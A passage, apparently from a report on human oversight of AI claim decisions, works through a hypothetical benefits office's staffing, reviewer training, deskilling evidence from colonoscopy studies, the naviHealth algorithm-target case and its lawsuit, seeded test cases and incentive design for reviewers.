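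Stopping the AI also has to be practical. If the office switched it off, caseworkers would face 8,800 extra claims a month, or nearly 3,700 hours of work at 25 minutes each. A manager would probably find a reason to leave it on. Stopping only the refusals would leave 1,600 claims, which take 400 hours at 15 minutes each. That is still a lot for an office with 500 hours of review a month, so it needs to plan for extra staff or provisional support in advance.

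The manager responsible for the backlog shouldn't be able to restart the AI alone. Someone without a processing target should confirm that the supplier has found the cause and corrected it. Caseworkers can then approve refusals one by one, as Doctronic's doctors do, until they have checked 300 of the affected kind without finding the fault. That shows only that the fault now affects fewer than 1% of these refusals, so validators should keep sampling them heavily for some months.

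## Staffing, skills and the quality of the work

The benefits office's 1,200 exceptions take 500 hours of work a month. The office pays a full-time caseworker for about 160 hours a month, but holidays, sickness, breaks and meetings take up about 50, which leaves 110 productive hours. The office would need 4.5 caseworkers (500/110) if they were busy every minute. If it plans for them to be busy 80% of the time, it needs 5.7 (500/(110 × 0.8)), so it has to employ six.

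### Why reviewers need spare time

A manager may regard the other 20% as waste, but claims arrive unevenly, and a reviewer can't use a quiet hour on Monday to handle claims that arrive on Wednesday. Suppose one reviewer receives claims at random and her handling times vary widely around their average. The average time from a claim's arrival to its completion is then

handling time / (1 − utilisation)

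where utilisation is the share of her working time that she spends on claims. When she is busy 80% of the time, a new claim finds on average 0.8/0.2, or four, claims ahead of it, including the one on her desk. Those take 100 minutes and the new one takes 25, which makes 125 minutes. At 95%, there are 19 claims ahead and the average is 500 minutes, longer than a working day. Going from 80% to 95% gets about a fifth more work out of the reviewer and makes claimants wait four times as long.

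Reviewers can shorten the wait by taking claims from one shared queue. The table shows the average minutes to completion for claims that take 25 minutes to handle.

| Share of time each reviewer is busy | One reviewer with her own queue | Six reviewers with a shared queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 26 |
| 80% | 125 | 36 |
| 90% | 250 | 56 |
| 95% | 500 | 97 |

When six reviewers share a queue, a claim waits only if all of them are busy. With separate queues, it may wait for one reviewer while another has nothing to do.

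By these figures, even five people would be fast enough. They would be busy 91% of the time and finish a claim in 68 minutes on average, when the office allows five working days. The reason to have a sixth person is to handle disruptions larger than random variation in arrivals. If one of five people resigned, the other four would have 440 hours for 500 hours of work, and the queue would grow by 144 claims a month until the office had trained a replacement. If one of six resigned, the rest could still keep up. If a payroll company's mistake added 125 hours of referrals, five people would need two and a half months to clear them, because they have only 50 spare hours a month. Six people have 160 spare hours a month and would need less than four weeks. Waymo needs much more spare capacity than an office whose claims can wait until the next day, because its cars may block a road while they wait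 for an answer.

Pooling works only if any reviewer can take any claim. An office with specialists can let each one take claims in her own subject first, then claims from the common queue when there are none. When an employer returns a handler's call, the office should also send the claim back to her, since anyone else would have to read the file from the start.

### Staffing the other jobs

The number of claims is a poor guide to how many staff discretionary work needs, because one hardship case can take as long as six simple checks. The office should sort claims by difficulty and measure how long each type takes. The example below allows 35 minutes, which includes 25 minutes for the review and 10 for the first view, written reasons and telephone calls that the fuller procedure requires. The most serious claims also get a second decision-maker.

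| Type of claim | Claims a month | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact to check | 400 | 10 | 67 |
| Ordinary judgment | 700 | 35 | 408 |
| Grave | 100 | 62.5 | 104 |
| Total | 1,200 | | 579 |

At 80% utilisation, 579 hours of work require seven people. If the number of grave claims doubled to 200 and ordinary ones fell to 600, the total would stay at 1,200 claims, but the work would rise to 625 hours and the office would need an eighth person. This is likely to happen as the AI improves, because it will settle more of the simple claims and leave caseworkers with the slow ones. A manager who still used the old average time per claim would conclude that the staff had become less productive.

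In sign-off review, the hours needed rise in proportion to the number of recommendations unless reviewers read faster. An office that takes on twice as many claims without hiring more reviewers is in effect choosing to have them read twice as fast.

The hours needed for sampled review depend on how precisely the office wants to know the error rate. The monthly check of 300 claims takes 125 hours, slightly more than one person's time. If the AI settled twice as many claims, the same 300 checks would give almost the same precision. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many checks and 4.5 people. Because nobody is waiting for the sample, validators can plan their month and need less spare time than exception handlers. Even a small office should have at least two validators, because a second person has to confirm each apparent error.

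### Whom to hire

Discretionary reviewers should be subject experts whose disagreement colleagues and managers take seriously. A newcomer may know the rules on irregular income well and still give way when a supervisor asks why she overrode the AI. The office needs experienced generalists to handle exceptions, because they share a queue in which one referral may depend on a payslip and the next on a tenancy agreement. Validators need to know how to look for errors, how the AI tends to fail, and enough statistics not to mistake two bad months for a trend.

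Hiring subject experts for all three jobs has a drawback, because experts may redo the AI's work instead of overseeing it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with experience of grading in computer science or psychology to oversee an AI that had marked 82 test answers. The participants had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Most still began to mark every answer themselves and compare their marks with the AI's. They later agreed that this was inefficient and that they could not have finished. One said they had known the task was oversight but had "reverted to old habits of grading exams".

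The participants then designed screens meant to stop them from doing their old job. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, and one separated finding errors from fixing them. The designs were untested and only on paper, and the participants had no training for the new task. Still, a benefits office that moves caseworkers into sampled review should expect some of them to redo every claim, and should tell them what to look for and when to stop.

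Years of experience don't reliably predict who will do well. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors, but the bail judges who improved on the algorithm were no more experienced than the others. The office can learn more by giving each candidate a work sample of 40 past claims with the AI's recommendations, 10 of them wrong. A candidate who corrects eight of the errors is probably better than one who corrects three. The test is too short to measure a false-override rate of 1%, because a reviewer with that rate would usually change none of the 30 correct recommendations. It would still identify someone who changes six of them.

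Good candidates may not want the job. In an October 2026 column for Business Today, a partner at the consultancy KPMG in India wrote that people see reviewing as a role with limited career value. The partner suggested making it a route into risk, product and AI governance work, and recruiting first from professionals whose jobs AI has changed. This is one consultant's opinion, without data, but recruiting such professionals first is sensible for an office that already employs them. It will work only for a time, because they learned to judge claims by deciding ordinary ones, which their successors will not have done.

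### Learning without routine cases

A caseworker with 110 productive hours a month can decide about 260 claims at 25 minutes each. Before the AI, most of these would have been ordinary, and a beginner could learn from them what a normal payslip looks like and how often honest people make small mistakes. She would have met a difficult claim occasionally, with a colleague nearby to correct her. With the AI, she decides the same number of claims, but all of them have been flagged as doubtful. The column in Business Today calls the general problem a paradox, because overseeing AI takes experienced people, and AI removes the work that gave them their experience.

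The office can estimate how many trainees it needs. If one experienced reviewer leaves each year and a replacement takes two years to train, it needs two trainees at any time. An office that starts training only when someone resigns will be short of a competent reviewer for two years. Trainees also slow down the people who teach them, so a manager under pressure will be tempted to stop taking them on. If that happens, no problem will be apparent for the first year or two.

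Experienced people may also lose skill, though this is harder to establish. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, they switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination.

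The researchers compared only examinations without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. When the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%. A hospital that compared only the later examinations would therefore have credited the AI with an improvement, although detection with AI was no higher than before its introduction.

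Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. But their study was observational, and other things also changed. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from the waiting list. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one. The doctors may have worked faster, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which could be partly a return to normal after an unusually good period. The most serious findings did not become rarer. Doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before, and cancers in eight patients, compared with six earlier, although these numbers are too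 small to be reassuring.

*Augmentation or erosion?* classes before-and-after studies like this one as "signal", meaning that they justify further research but don't demonstrate an effect. The study's researchers similarly wrote, in their reply to published letters, that they had designed it to generate hypotheses.

### A Norwegian trial with a different result

A later study found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured skill by the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

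| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant improvement was among the inexperienced doctors while they used the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate without AI was almost the same at the end as at the beginning. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse afterwards than before, five did better and two stayed about the same.

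The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would make it more a lapse of attention than a loss of ability, but it would still be a problem for an office that intends to use AI permanently and needs its staff to cope when it fails.

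The Norwegian result also has weaknesses. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Doctors estimated polyp size by eye, and the trial lasted long enough for beginners to improve through practice alone. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish figure. The combined evidence justifies checking whether reviewers can still work without AI, rather than assuming that they can't.

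AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. A mark on a screen shows a trainee where to look, and she can then examine the spot herself, whereas a recommendation to refuse a claim gives a trainee much less to learn from.

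### Keeping reviewers in practice

It is not always a loss when people stop using a skill. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation and distinguish it from automation bias. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame may pay more attention to seeing the whole bowel and deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues think this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduling practice with the AI off and measuring performance separately with and without it.

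The benefits office should apply the same distinction when it decides which skills its caseworkers practise. They need to be able to notice an implausible figure and judge whether overtime is regular, because they can't correct the AI without those skills. They don't need to add up a year of payslips by hand as quickly as they used to.

Caseworkers keep these skills in use by deciding some claims unaided, working from the original documents without seeing a recommendation at any point. The office already needs such decisions because it must blindly re-review a sample of 300 automatic decisions each month. If eight people share the sample, each decides 37 or 38 mostly ordinary claims a month without AI. The same 125 hours of work give the staff practice and the office an estimate of the AI's error rate.

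The Polish figures are a reason not to expect too much from regular unaided work. After the AI's introduction, doctors there still did nearly half of colonoscopies without it, yet detection in those was lower than before. If the AI caused that fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Unaided cases may therefore be more useful for testing skill than for preserving it. An office that compares each caseworker's unaided decisions with confirmed answers will at least find out if her judgment is getting worse.

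Shadow decisions are better suited to beginners. A trainee decides a claim on her own, an experienced caseworker makes the official decision on the same claim, and the two compare their reasons. If they do this for 40 claims a month and discuss each for ten minutes, the trainee spends about 17 hours on decisions, and both spend nearly seven hours on discussions. The office can add old claims with known errors, so that the trainee sees a misread payslip before one leads to somebody losing their home. Another letter published alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues proposes periodic sessions without AI and structured tests of competence for trainee doctors. The equivalents here would be unaided cases and a work sample.

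People who rotate between jobs learn things they can't learn from files. A caseworker who spends a month at the front desk hears why people fill in the income box wrongly, and a validator who handles exceptions learns which errors can't be seen in the records. People are slower for their first week or two in each job, however, so very frequent moves would waste much of the benefit.

All this takes paid time. If each of six exception handlers spends eight hours a month on training, their utilisation rises from 76% to 82%. That is tolerable, but only if the office books the hours in advance. Training left for when the queue is short will not happen in months when the queue is long. Most reviewers asked to study in the evening will not do it, and those with children or a second job will study least.

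### Applying work-design theory

Reviewers with enough time and skill may still do the job badly if it bores them or seems pointless. Work design is the branch of organisational psychology that studies how the content and organisation of a job affect motivation and performance. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues use a work design model called SMART, in which good work is stimulating, gives a sense of mastery, allows autonomy, connects people with others, and makes tolerable demands. Reviewers therefore need some variety, a say in how they work, feedback on the results and a reason to think the work matters.

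The participants in the grading workshops had little of this. They said they felt bored, tired, frustrated or useless. One focused on answers with full marks, because errors there were easiest to find, and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI would wrongly have failed, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Both were correcting errors, but only the second participant's corrections helped the students.

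That difference could distort a benefits office's results. Validators who enjoy reversing wrongful refusals but dislike reporting wrongful awards will find fewer wrongful awards, and the office will underestimate how many there are. The office should explain to validators why both kinds of error matter, for example because a claimant who receives too much may later have to pay it back. It should also compare how many errors of each kind they catch among claims with known answers.

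In the three-month study of university tutors, the tutors had enough freedom and a manageable workload, but they disliked the repetition, the uncertain effect of their feedback and their distance from the students. One called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". After two months, the researchers added several features to the tutors' screens and used the tutors' comments to change the AI assistant's instructions. Seven of the eight then reported a greater sense of mastery. Tutors also liked a page for sharing odd conversations with each other, which they had already been doing through private channels.

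Faas and colleagues conclude that better screens can't remove doubts about the value of the work if reviewers never see what follows from their corrections. They also found that the tutors lacked a common standard for how the assistant should behave. One tutor realised they had judged similar behaviour in opposite ways in two conversations. A screen can show reviewers that they disagree, but someone with authority has to decide what counts as an error. These findings come from eight students in one course, who used the changed screens for only about three weeks, so they are suggestions for an office to try more than results to copy.

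The benefits office could easily give handlers feedback in a short monthly note. A handler might learn that three of her decisions were appealed and two upheld, and that her overtime referrals had contributed to a new rule. Autonomy needs more care, because a validator must review a random sample of claims and so can't choose what to review as the tutors can. She can still choose which additional checks to run, such as a search for other errors like one she has just found, and when in the week to work through the sample.

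Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, but Faas and colleagues warn that reviewers who learn from the system they are checking may become less independent of it. A new caseworker who learned what counts as regular income from the AI's explanations, for example, would find it hard to notice when the AI was wrong about it. Her training should start from the rules and from payslips.

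### Mental fatigue

Overseeing AI can also tire people even when their hours are reasonable. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 workers at large American companies and defines brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the AI users said they had experienced it, and people who used several tools or oversaw several AI agents were most at risk. Respondents described mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives rates of 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources and about 9% among managers.

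The researchers link the condition to more errors and a greater wish to resign, but they rely on workers' own reports. Someone who is tired and unhappy at work may blame the AI and also remember more mistakes. Most of the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The survey covered AI use in general, and none of its published categories matches a benefits reviewer. The survey is weaker evidence than Anthropic's permission-prompt test, which measured a falling catch rate directly.

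Julie Bedard told Axios that her survey team had seen the problem in people others regarded as high performers. This matters for job design because managers tend to give such people the most claims and the newest tools, and may be the last to suspect that they are struggling.

Limiting each person's time on sign-off also affects hiring. With a limit of two hours a day, a caseworker who is present 17 days a month can do 34 hours of sign-off. The office would then need about 15 people to cover its 500 hours. The total work stays the same, so the limit makes sense only if the office has other work for them during the rest of the day.

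Variety can be tiring when it means constant switching. beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), which reprints the opening of the article by Bedard and colleagues, describes employees toggling between more and more tools. A reviewer who handles exceptions in the morning and unaided claims in the afternoon has a varied day, but if her screen alternates between the two every few minutes, she has to remember each time which job she is doing.

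### Combining the jobs

The office could employ six exception handlers and two validators, or it could give eight people a share of both jobs.

| Work | Hours per person a month |
|---|---|
| Exceptions | 62.5 |
| Blind re-review of the sample | 15.6 |
| Training and case discussion | 8 |
| Unassigned | 23.9 |
| Total | 110 |

Each person would be busy 78% of the time. The headcount is the same as with separate jobs, but everyone sees ordinary claims and practises without AI, and eight people can absorb a surge of exceptions more easily than six. One of them, or a part-time specialist, still has to know enough statistics to draw and interpret the sample.

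Under this arrangement, all eight people would have a good reason to postpone the sample in a busy month, because claimants are waiting for answers only on the exceptions. The person in charge of the sample should therefore be able to reserve hours for it, and should not also be responsible for the length of the queue.

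## Measuring and rewarding reviewers' work

Reviewers who are short of time put the work their manager counts first. In the benefits office, that would probably be closed claims, because the case system counts them automatically. It can just as easily report how often each reviewer agrees with the AI. Both figures are useful for planning but make poor targets.

A reviewer can always close claims faster by checking less, and her time per claim doesn't show which checks she skipped. A speed target can also penalise an exception handler who automates simple checks, because the remaining claims take longer on average and her team appears to have slowed down.

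Agreement with the AI is a worse target, because a reviewer who approves everything without opening a file scores 100%. Overall accuracy also hardly separates good reviewers from bad ones. Approving every recommendation unread would make 97.0% of decisions right, and the office's reviewers reach only 97.5%. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues argue in *When Thinking Pays Off* that the usual incentives in work with AI are one reason people follow its advice even when their own judgment would have been better.

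### naviHealth's 1% target

The best-known example of an agreement target comes from American health insurance. A 2023 series by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, describes naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. The company manages nursing-home stays for members of private plans under Medicare, the government's health insurance mainly for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will need to stay by comparing them with a database of six million others. According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%.

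The company added up the days across all of a case manager's patients. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay no more than 101. One case manager whom STAT observed had 27 patients. Suppose the algorithm predicted 17 days for each, or 459 in all. The target would then allow fewer than five extra days, and a single patient who caught pneumonia could use them all. If the predictions were right on average and individual stays varied around them with a standard deviation of six days, the total would exceed the limit by chance about 44% of the time.

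Former employees told STAT that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said naviHealth fired her for failing to meet performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on her caseload. The company replied that the target was one of several measures, that it never applied the target to an individual patient's care, and that supervisors looked for the reasons when someone missed it. It also said that only doctors issued refusals, under Medicare's criteria.

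That reply doesn't fully answer the criticism. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) explains that care coordinators, who apparently do the same job, may approve coverage but not deny it. If they can't tell whether a stay is necessary, they refer the case to a doctor. A coordinator's discretion is therefore largely limited to approving more days, and every extra day counts against the target. Even if the doctors never looked at the algorithm, the target would give a coordinator a reason to approve fewer days herself and refer more cases to the doctors, who can deny coverage.

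### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man whose coverage ended about 19 days into his rehabilitation for a broken leg and ankle. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but he let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide what it covered, and the case is now about whether it kept that promise. The court has not yet ruled on whether the algorithm made the decisions.

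The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce records dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of all care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on nursing-home care. The company had handed over evaluation documents only for medical directors involved in nursing-home claims. The court reasoned that any change in incentives after UnitedHealth introduced nH Predict was relevant. An employer's performance targets can therefore become evidence of whether its reviewers or the tool made the decisions.

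The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth in 2019. The targets that STAT reported date from 2022 and 2023, so the increase is weak evidence about their effect. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that the lawsuit's widely quoted "90% error rate" is the alleged share of appealed refusals that were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals could be much lower.

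The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to be treated as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken objects in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the request came too late, because the plaintiffs had argued from the start that members overpaid for their insurance.

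### A scorecard for each job

A measure should cover what the reviewer is there to do. Reviewers can find an easy way to score well on almost any measure, so the office should look for it before adopting the measure.

| Job | Measure | Easy way to score well | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary reviewer | Quality of written reasons | Reuse a good explanation from another claim | Compare the reasons with the file |
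| Discretionary reviewer | Consistency on blind re-review | Always give the most common answer | Correct for chance agreement |
| Exception handler | Correct resolutions | Escalate every hard claim | Count unnecessary escalations |
| Exception handler | Few reopened claims | Approve doubtful claims, since few people contest an award | Check a sample of approvals |
| Exception handler | Causes removed | Report many trivial causes | Count the hours the whole team saves |
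| Validator | Catch rate | Override everything | Report it with the false-override rate |
| Validator | False-override rate | Override nothing | Report it with the catch rate |

A senior caseworker could judge a discretionary reviewer's reasons by reading ten of her explanations each quarter and checking that each one relies on facts in the file and addresses the strongest evidence against her conclusion. He shouldn't see the AI's recommendation, because he may rate reasons that support it more highly. A second senior caseworker should score some of the same explanations to check that the scores don't just reflect one person's taste.

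For exception handlers, a reopened claim counts as a mistake only if the handler could have found the problem at the time. If a claimant loses her job in May, that doesn't make April's decision wrong. Handlers should get credit as a team when they remove a cause, because one person may notice the overtime problem, another collect the examples, and a third persuade the supplier to change the software.

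Validators' false overrides are fairly easy to count because a second person can check every override. If 15 people share the sign-off of 10,000 claims, each makes about 16 overrides a month, of which six or seven are mistakes. The errors a validator misses are harder to count because they look the same in her records as the correct recommendations she approved, so the office needs test cases to count them.

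### Blind re-review

In blind re-review, a second caseworker decides the claim without seeing the first caseworker's reasons. She still needs the notes of any telephone call with the employer, because she can't repeat the questions for every check. Caseworkers should therefore record what the employer told them separately from what they concluded. If the two decisions differ, a third caseworker judges whether one is wrong or both are reasonable.

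Simple agreement makes reviewers look more consistent than they are. If two caseworkers each approve 80% of claims, chance alone would make them agree on 68%, because both would approve 64% and both would refuse 4%. A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If the two actually agree on 90% of claims, kappa is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. It would be 1 if they always agreed and 0 if they agreed no more often than by chance. A caseworker who approved everything would agree with her colleague on 80% of claims but have a kappa of 0.

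A low kappa doesn't show which of the two is at fault, so each caseworker's claims should go to several colleagues. Each person's sample is also small. If the office re-reviews 40 of a caseworker's claims a year and disagreement on 10% is normal, chance alone will usually produce anything from one to eight disagreements. The office can use such figures to compare teams or types of claim, but for an individual they are mainly a reason to read the disputed files together.

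### Seeded cases

Airport security provides the model for measuring the errors that reviewers miss. Few screeners encounter a real bomb, so an airport can't judge them by the bombs they find. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag without the screener's knowledge. After she decides whether the bag contains a threat, the software records her result and shows her that the threat was artificial and whether she caught it. She then examines the image of the real bag without the added picture.

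The benefits office could similarly build a test from the payslip on which the AI read 1,300 as 13,000. Someone copies an old claim with that error, changes the names and account numbers, and checks that the documents are still consistent. Two experienced caseworkers decide the claim independently, and the office uses it only if they agree. The software then adds the claim, with the AI's wrong recommendation, to a validator's queue at a random time. After she decides, she sees on her screen that it was a test and which line she should have noticed.

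Testing validators with copies of closed claims is safer than showing them false recommendations on live ones. An airport screener can look at the real bag again once the test image of a weapon disappears, but a false recommendation to refuse may still influence a validator when she decides the real claim.

The tests should resemble the AI's real errors in kind and difficulty. If every test contained an extra zero, validators would learn to look for extra zeros, and the office would overestimate how often they catch a misjudged overtime payment. The office can check for this by comparing the catch rate on tests with the catch rate on real errors found by blind re-review. A large gap would mean that the tests are too easy or that validators have learned to recognise them. The office should also include some odd-looking claims that the AI got right, so that validators can't assume every odd-looking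 claim contains an error.

Test claims must never lead to a real letter or payment. The safest approach is to give them a marker that reviewers can't see and set the payment and mailing systems to reject anything that carries it. The office should try this with a few claims before testing begins. It must also leave test claims out of its statistics on claims and errors. A conscientious validator may ring the employer named on the payslip, so the phone number on a test claim should reach a colleague who knows the answers.

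### How many tests are enough

The number of seeded errors needed to estimate a catch rate h to within a margin m, at 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × h(1 − h)/m²

If a reviewer catches 50% of errors, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 seeded errors. A margin of five points would take 384. If a validator signs off 667 claims a month and 2% of her queue consists of seeded errors, she sees about 13 a month and reaches 96 after about seven months. Reviewing all 96 takes her less than five hours, though creating them takes much longer.

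The office can't reliably rank its validators even after testing each one 96 times. The margin of error on the difference between two validators' catch rates is about 14 points, so one who catches 45% may be as good as another who catches 55%. But the office can measure the whole team much sooner. In a month, fifteen validators with eight tests each produce 120 results, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about nine points.

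Seeding errors also changes the performance it measures. If the AI is wrong on 1% of claims and another 2% are seeded errors, two-thirds of the errors a validator meets are tests. People catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so she may also become better at catching the real ones. This benefit would probably fade if the tests stopped, so an office that seeds errors for only one month a year would probably overestimate the share its validators catch during the rest of the year.

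### Fairness to the people tested

Before testing starts, the office should tell reviewers that their queues will contain tests, roughly how many there will be and what managers will do with the results, but not which claims are tests. If the testing were secret, reviewers would behave slightly more naturally for a few weeks, until somebody found out. After that, they might treat every strange claim as a trap. If all reviewers receive tests at random from the same collection, the office can't deliberately give some of them harder ones. Reviewers should also be able to challenge the official answer, since the person who wrote the test may have misread the rules.

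Managers should not act on a few results. A validator who really catches half of all errors will catch three or fewer out of ten about 17% of the time. In a team of 15 such people, two or three would look poor after the first ten tests through bad luck. The KPMG partner writing in Business Today wants employers to use figures on reviewers to find out who needs support, training or more authority, not to punish anyone. That is clearly right for early results. But if someone's catch rate is still 15% after a hundred tests and extra training, the office should move her to other work, because the errors she misses cost claimants money.

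### Why paying for speed costs accuracy

If the office can measure good work, it may want to pay more for it. The main difficulty, which the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), is that stronger rewards for the tasks an employer can measure draw effort away from those it can't. A fixed salary may then produce better work than a bonus, even though the bonus makes people work harder.

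For example, a caseworker with 110 productive hours a month decides 264 claims at 25 minutes each. The office offers her a bonus of 3 for every claim above that number. By skipping some telephone calls, she cuts her average to 20 minutes, decides 330 claims and earns 198 more. The office pays her the 198 and saves 1,320 in review time on the extra 66 claims. But if her error rate rises from 5% to 8%, about ten more of her 330 decisions are wrong, and those errors cost about 4,000. A manager who sees only the number of claims would still rate her the best caseworker in the office.

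Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that easily measured tasks don't compete with hard-to-measure ones for the same person's time. That conflicts with the plan to have eight people share exceptions and blind re-review so that they stay in practice. An office that prefers the mixed job shouldn't pay bonuses for exceptions, because that would discourage reviewers from spending time on blind re-review.

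### Why vigilance becomes more expensive

The office might pay reviewers for accuracy instead. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a problem with this approach, which the business scholars Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI becomes more reliable, reviewers spend their effort on outputs that are almost always correct, and the pay needed to keep them attentive rises sharply.

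Suppose that checking a claim carefully takes effort that a reviewer values at 1, and she cares only about pay. The office gives her a bonus for each claim that ends with the right decision. If the AI is wrong 3% of the time and she catches half the errors, careful checking raises her chance of the bonus by only 1.5 percentage points, from 97% to 98.5%. The bonus must therefore be at least 1/0.015, or about 67, to justify the effort, and the office must also pay it on all the claims that would have been right anyway. The table shows the cost for 10,000 claims, assuming that each wrong decision costs 400 and leaving out false overrides and ordinary wages.

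| AI's error rate | Bonus per right decision | Total bonuses | Value of the errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 67 | 657,000 | 60,000 |
| 1% | 200 | 1,990,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 19,990,000 | 2,000 |

No office would pay these sums, and real reviewers have other reasons to check claims, such as pride in their work or concern for the claimant. But the direction is right, so a realistic accuracy bonus will have little effect on a bored reviewer.

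Seeding the queue with known errors makes it less expensive to reward careful review. If 2% of the queue is seeded errors and the office pays 100 for each one caught, a careful reviewer has a 1% chance of earning 100 on any claim. That just covers her effort, whatever the AI's error rate. The bonuses come to about 10,000 a month. The errors prevented are worth more than that when the AI's error rate is 3% or 1%, but less when it is below 0.5%, in which case the office would do better to stop checking every claim.

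A bonus for catching seeded errors also needs a deduction for false overrides, because reviewers could otherwise earn it by rejecting every recommendation. Once pay depends on the tests, reviewers have a reason to warn each other about them. For most offices, it is probably better to pay a fixed salary and use seeded cases for training and feedback.

### Being accountable for accuracy

Reviewers may also pay more attention if they expect to explain their work to someone. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this with students who carried out a simulated flight task using an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid had failed to report, and followed the aid less often when it was wrong. Making students accountable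 for other parts of the task, such as response time, did not have this effect.

Students in a simulator have less to lose than caseworkers, and an earlier experiment with professionals was less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling airline pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but an employer can't create that feeling by telling people they are accountable.

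naviHealth's managers also held people to account. Former case managers told STAT that when patients appealed and stayed longer, supervisors asked what staff could have done differently to get them out by the predicted date. If those accounts are accurate, staff had to justify departing from the algorithm but not following it. The benefits office could instead ask each caseworker to explain three randomly chosen decisions a month, including some in which she agreed with the AI. It should choose them before anyone knows whether the claimant has appealed, so that the conversation deals with how she checked the claim.

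### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

An organisation can run a careful quality programme for years without improving its decisions. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, used no AI, but its staff did much the same work as validators. From 2003 to 2016, a team of lawyers checked a random sample of about 5% of its judges' draft decisions before release. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it. The Board regularly reported that more than 90% of its decisions were accurate.

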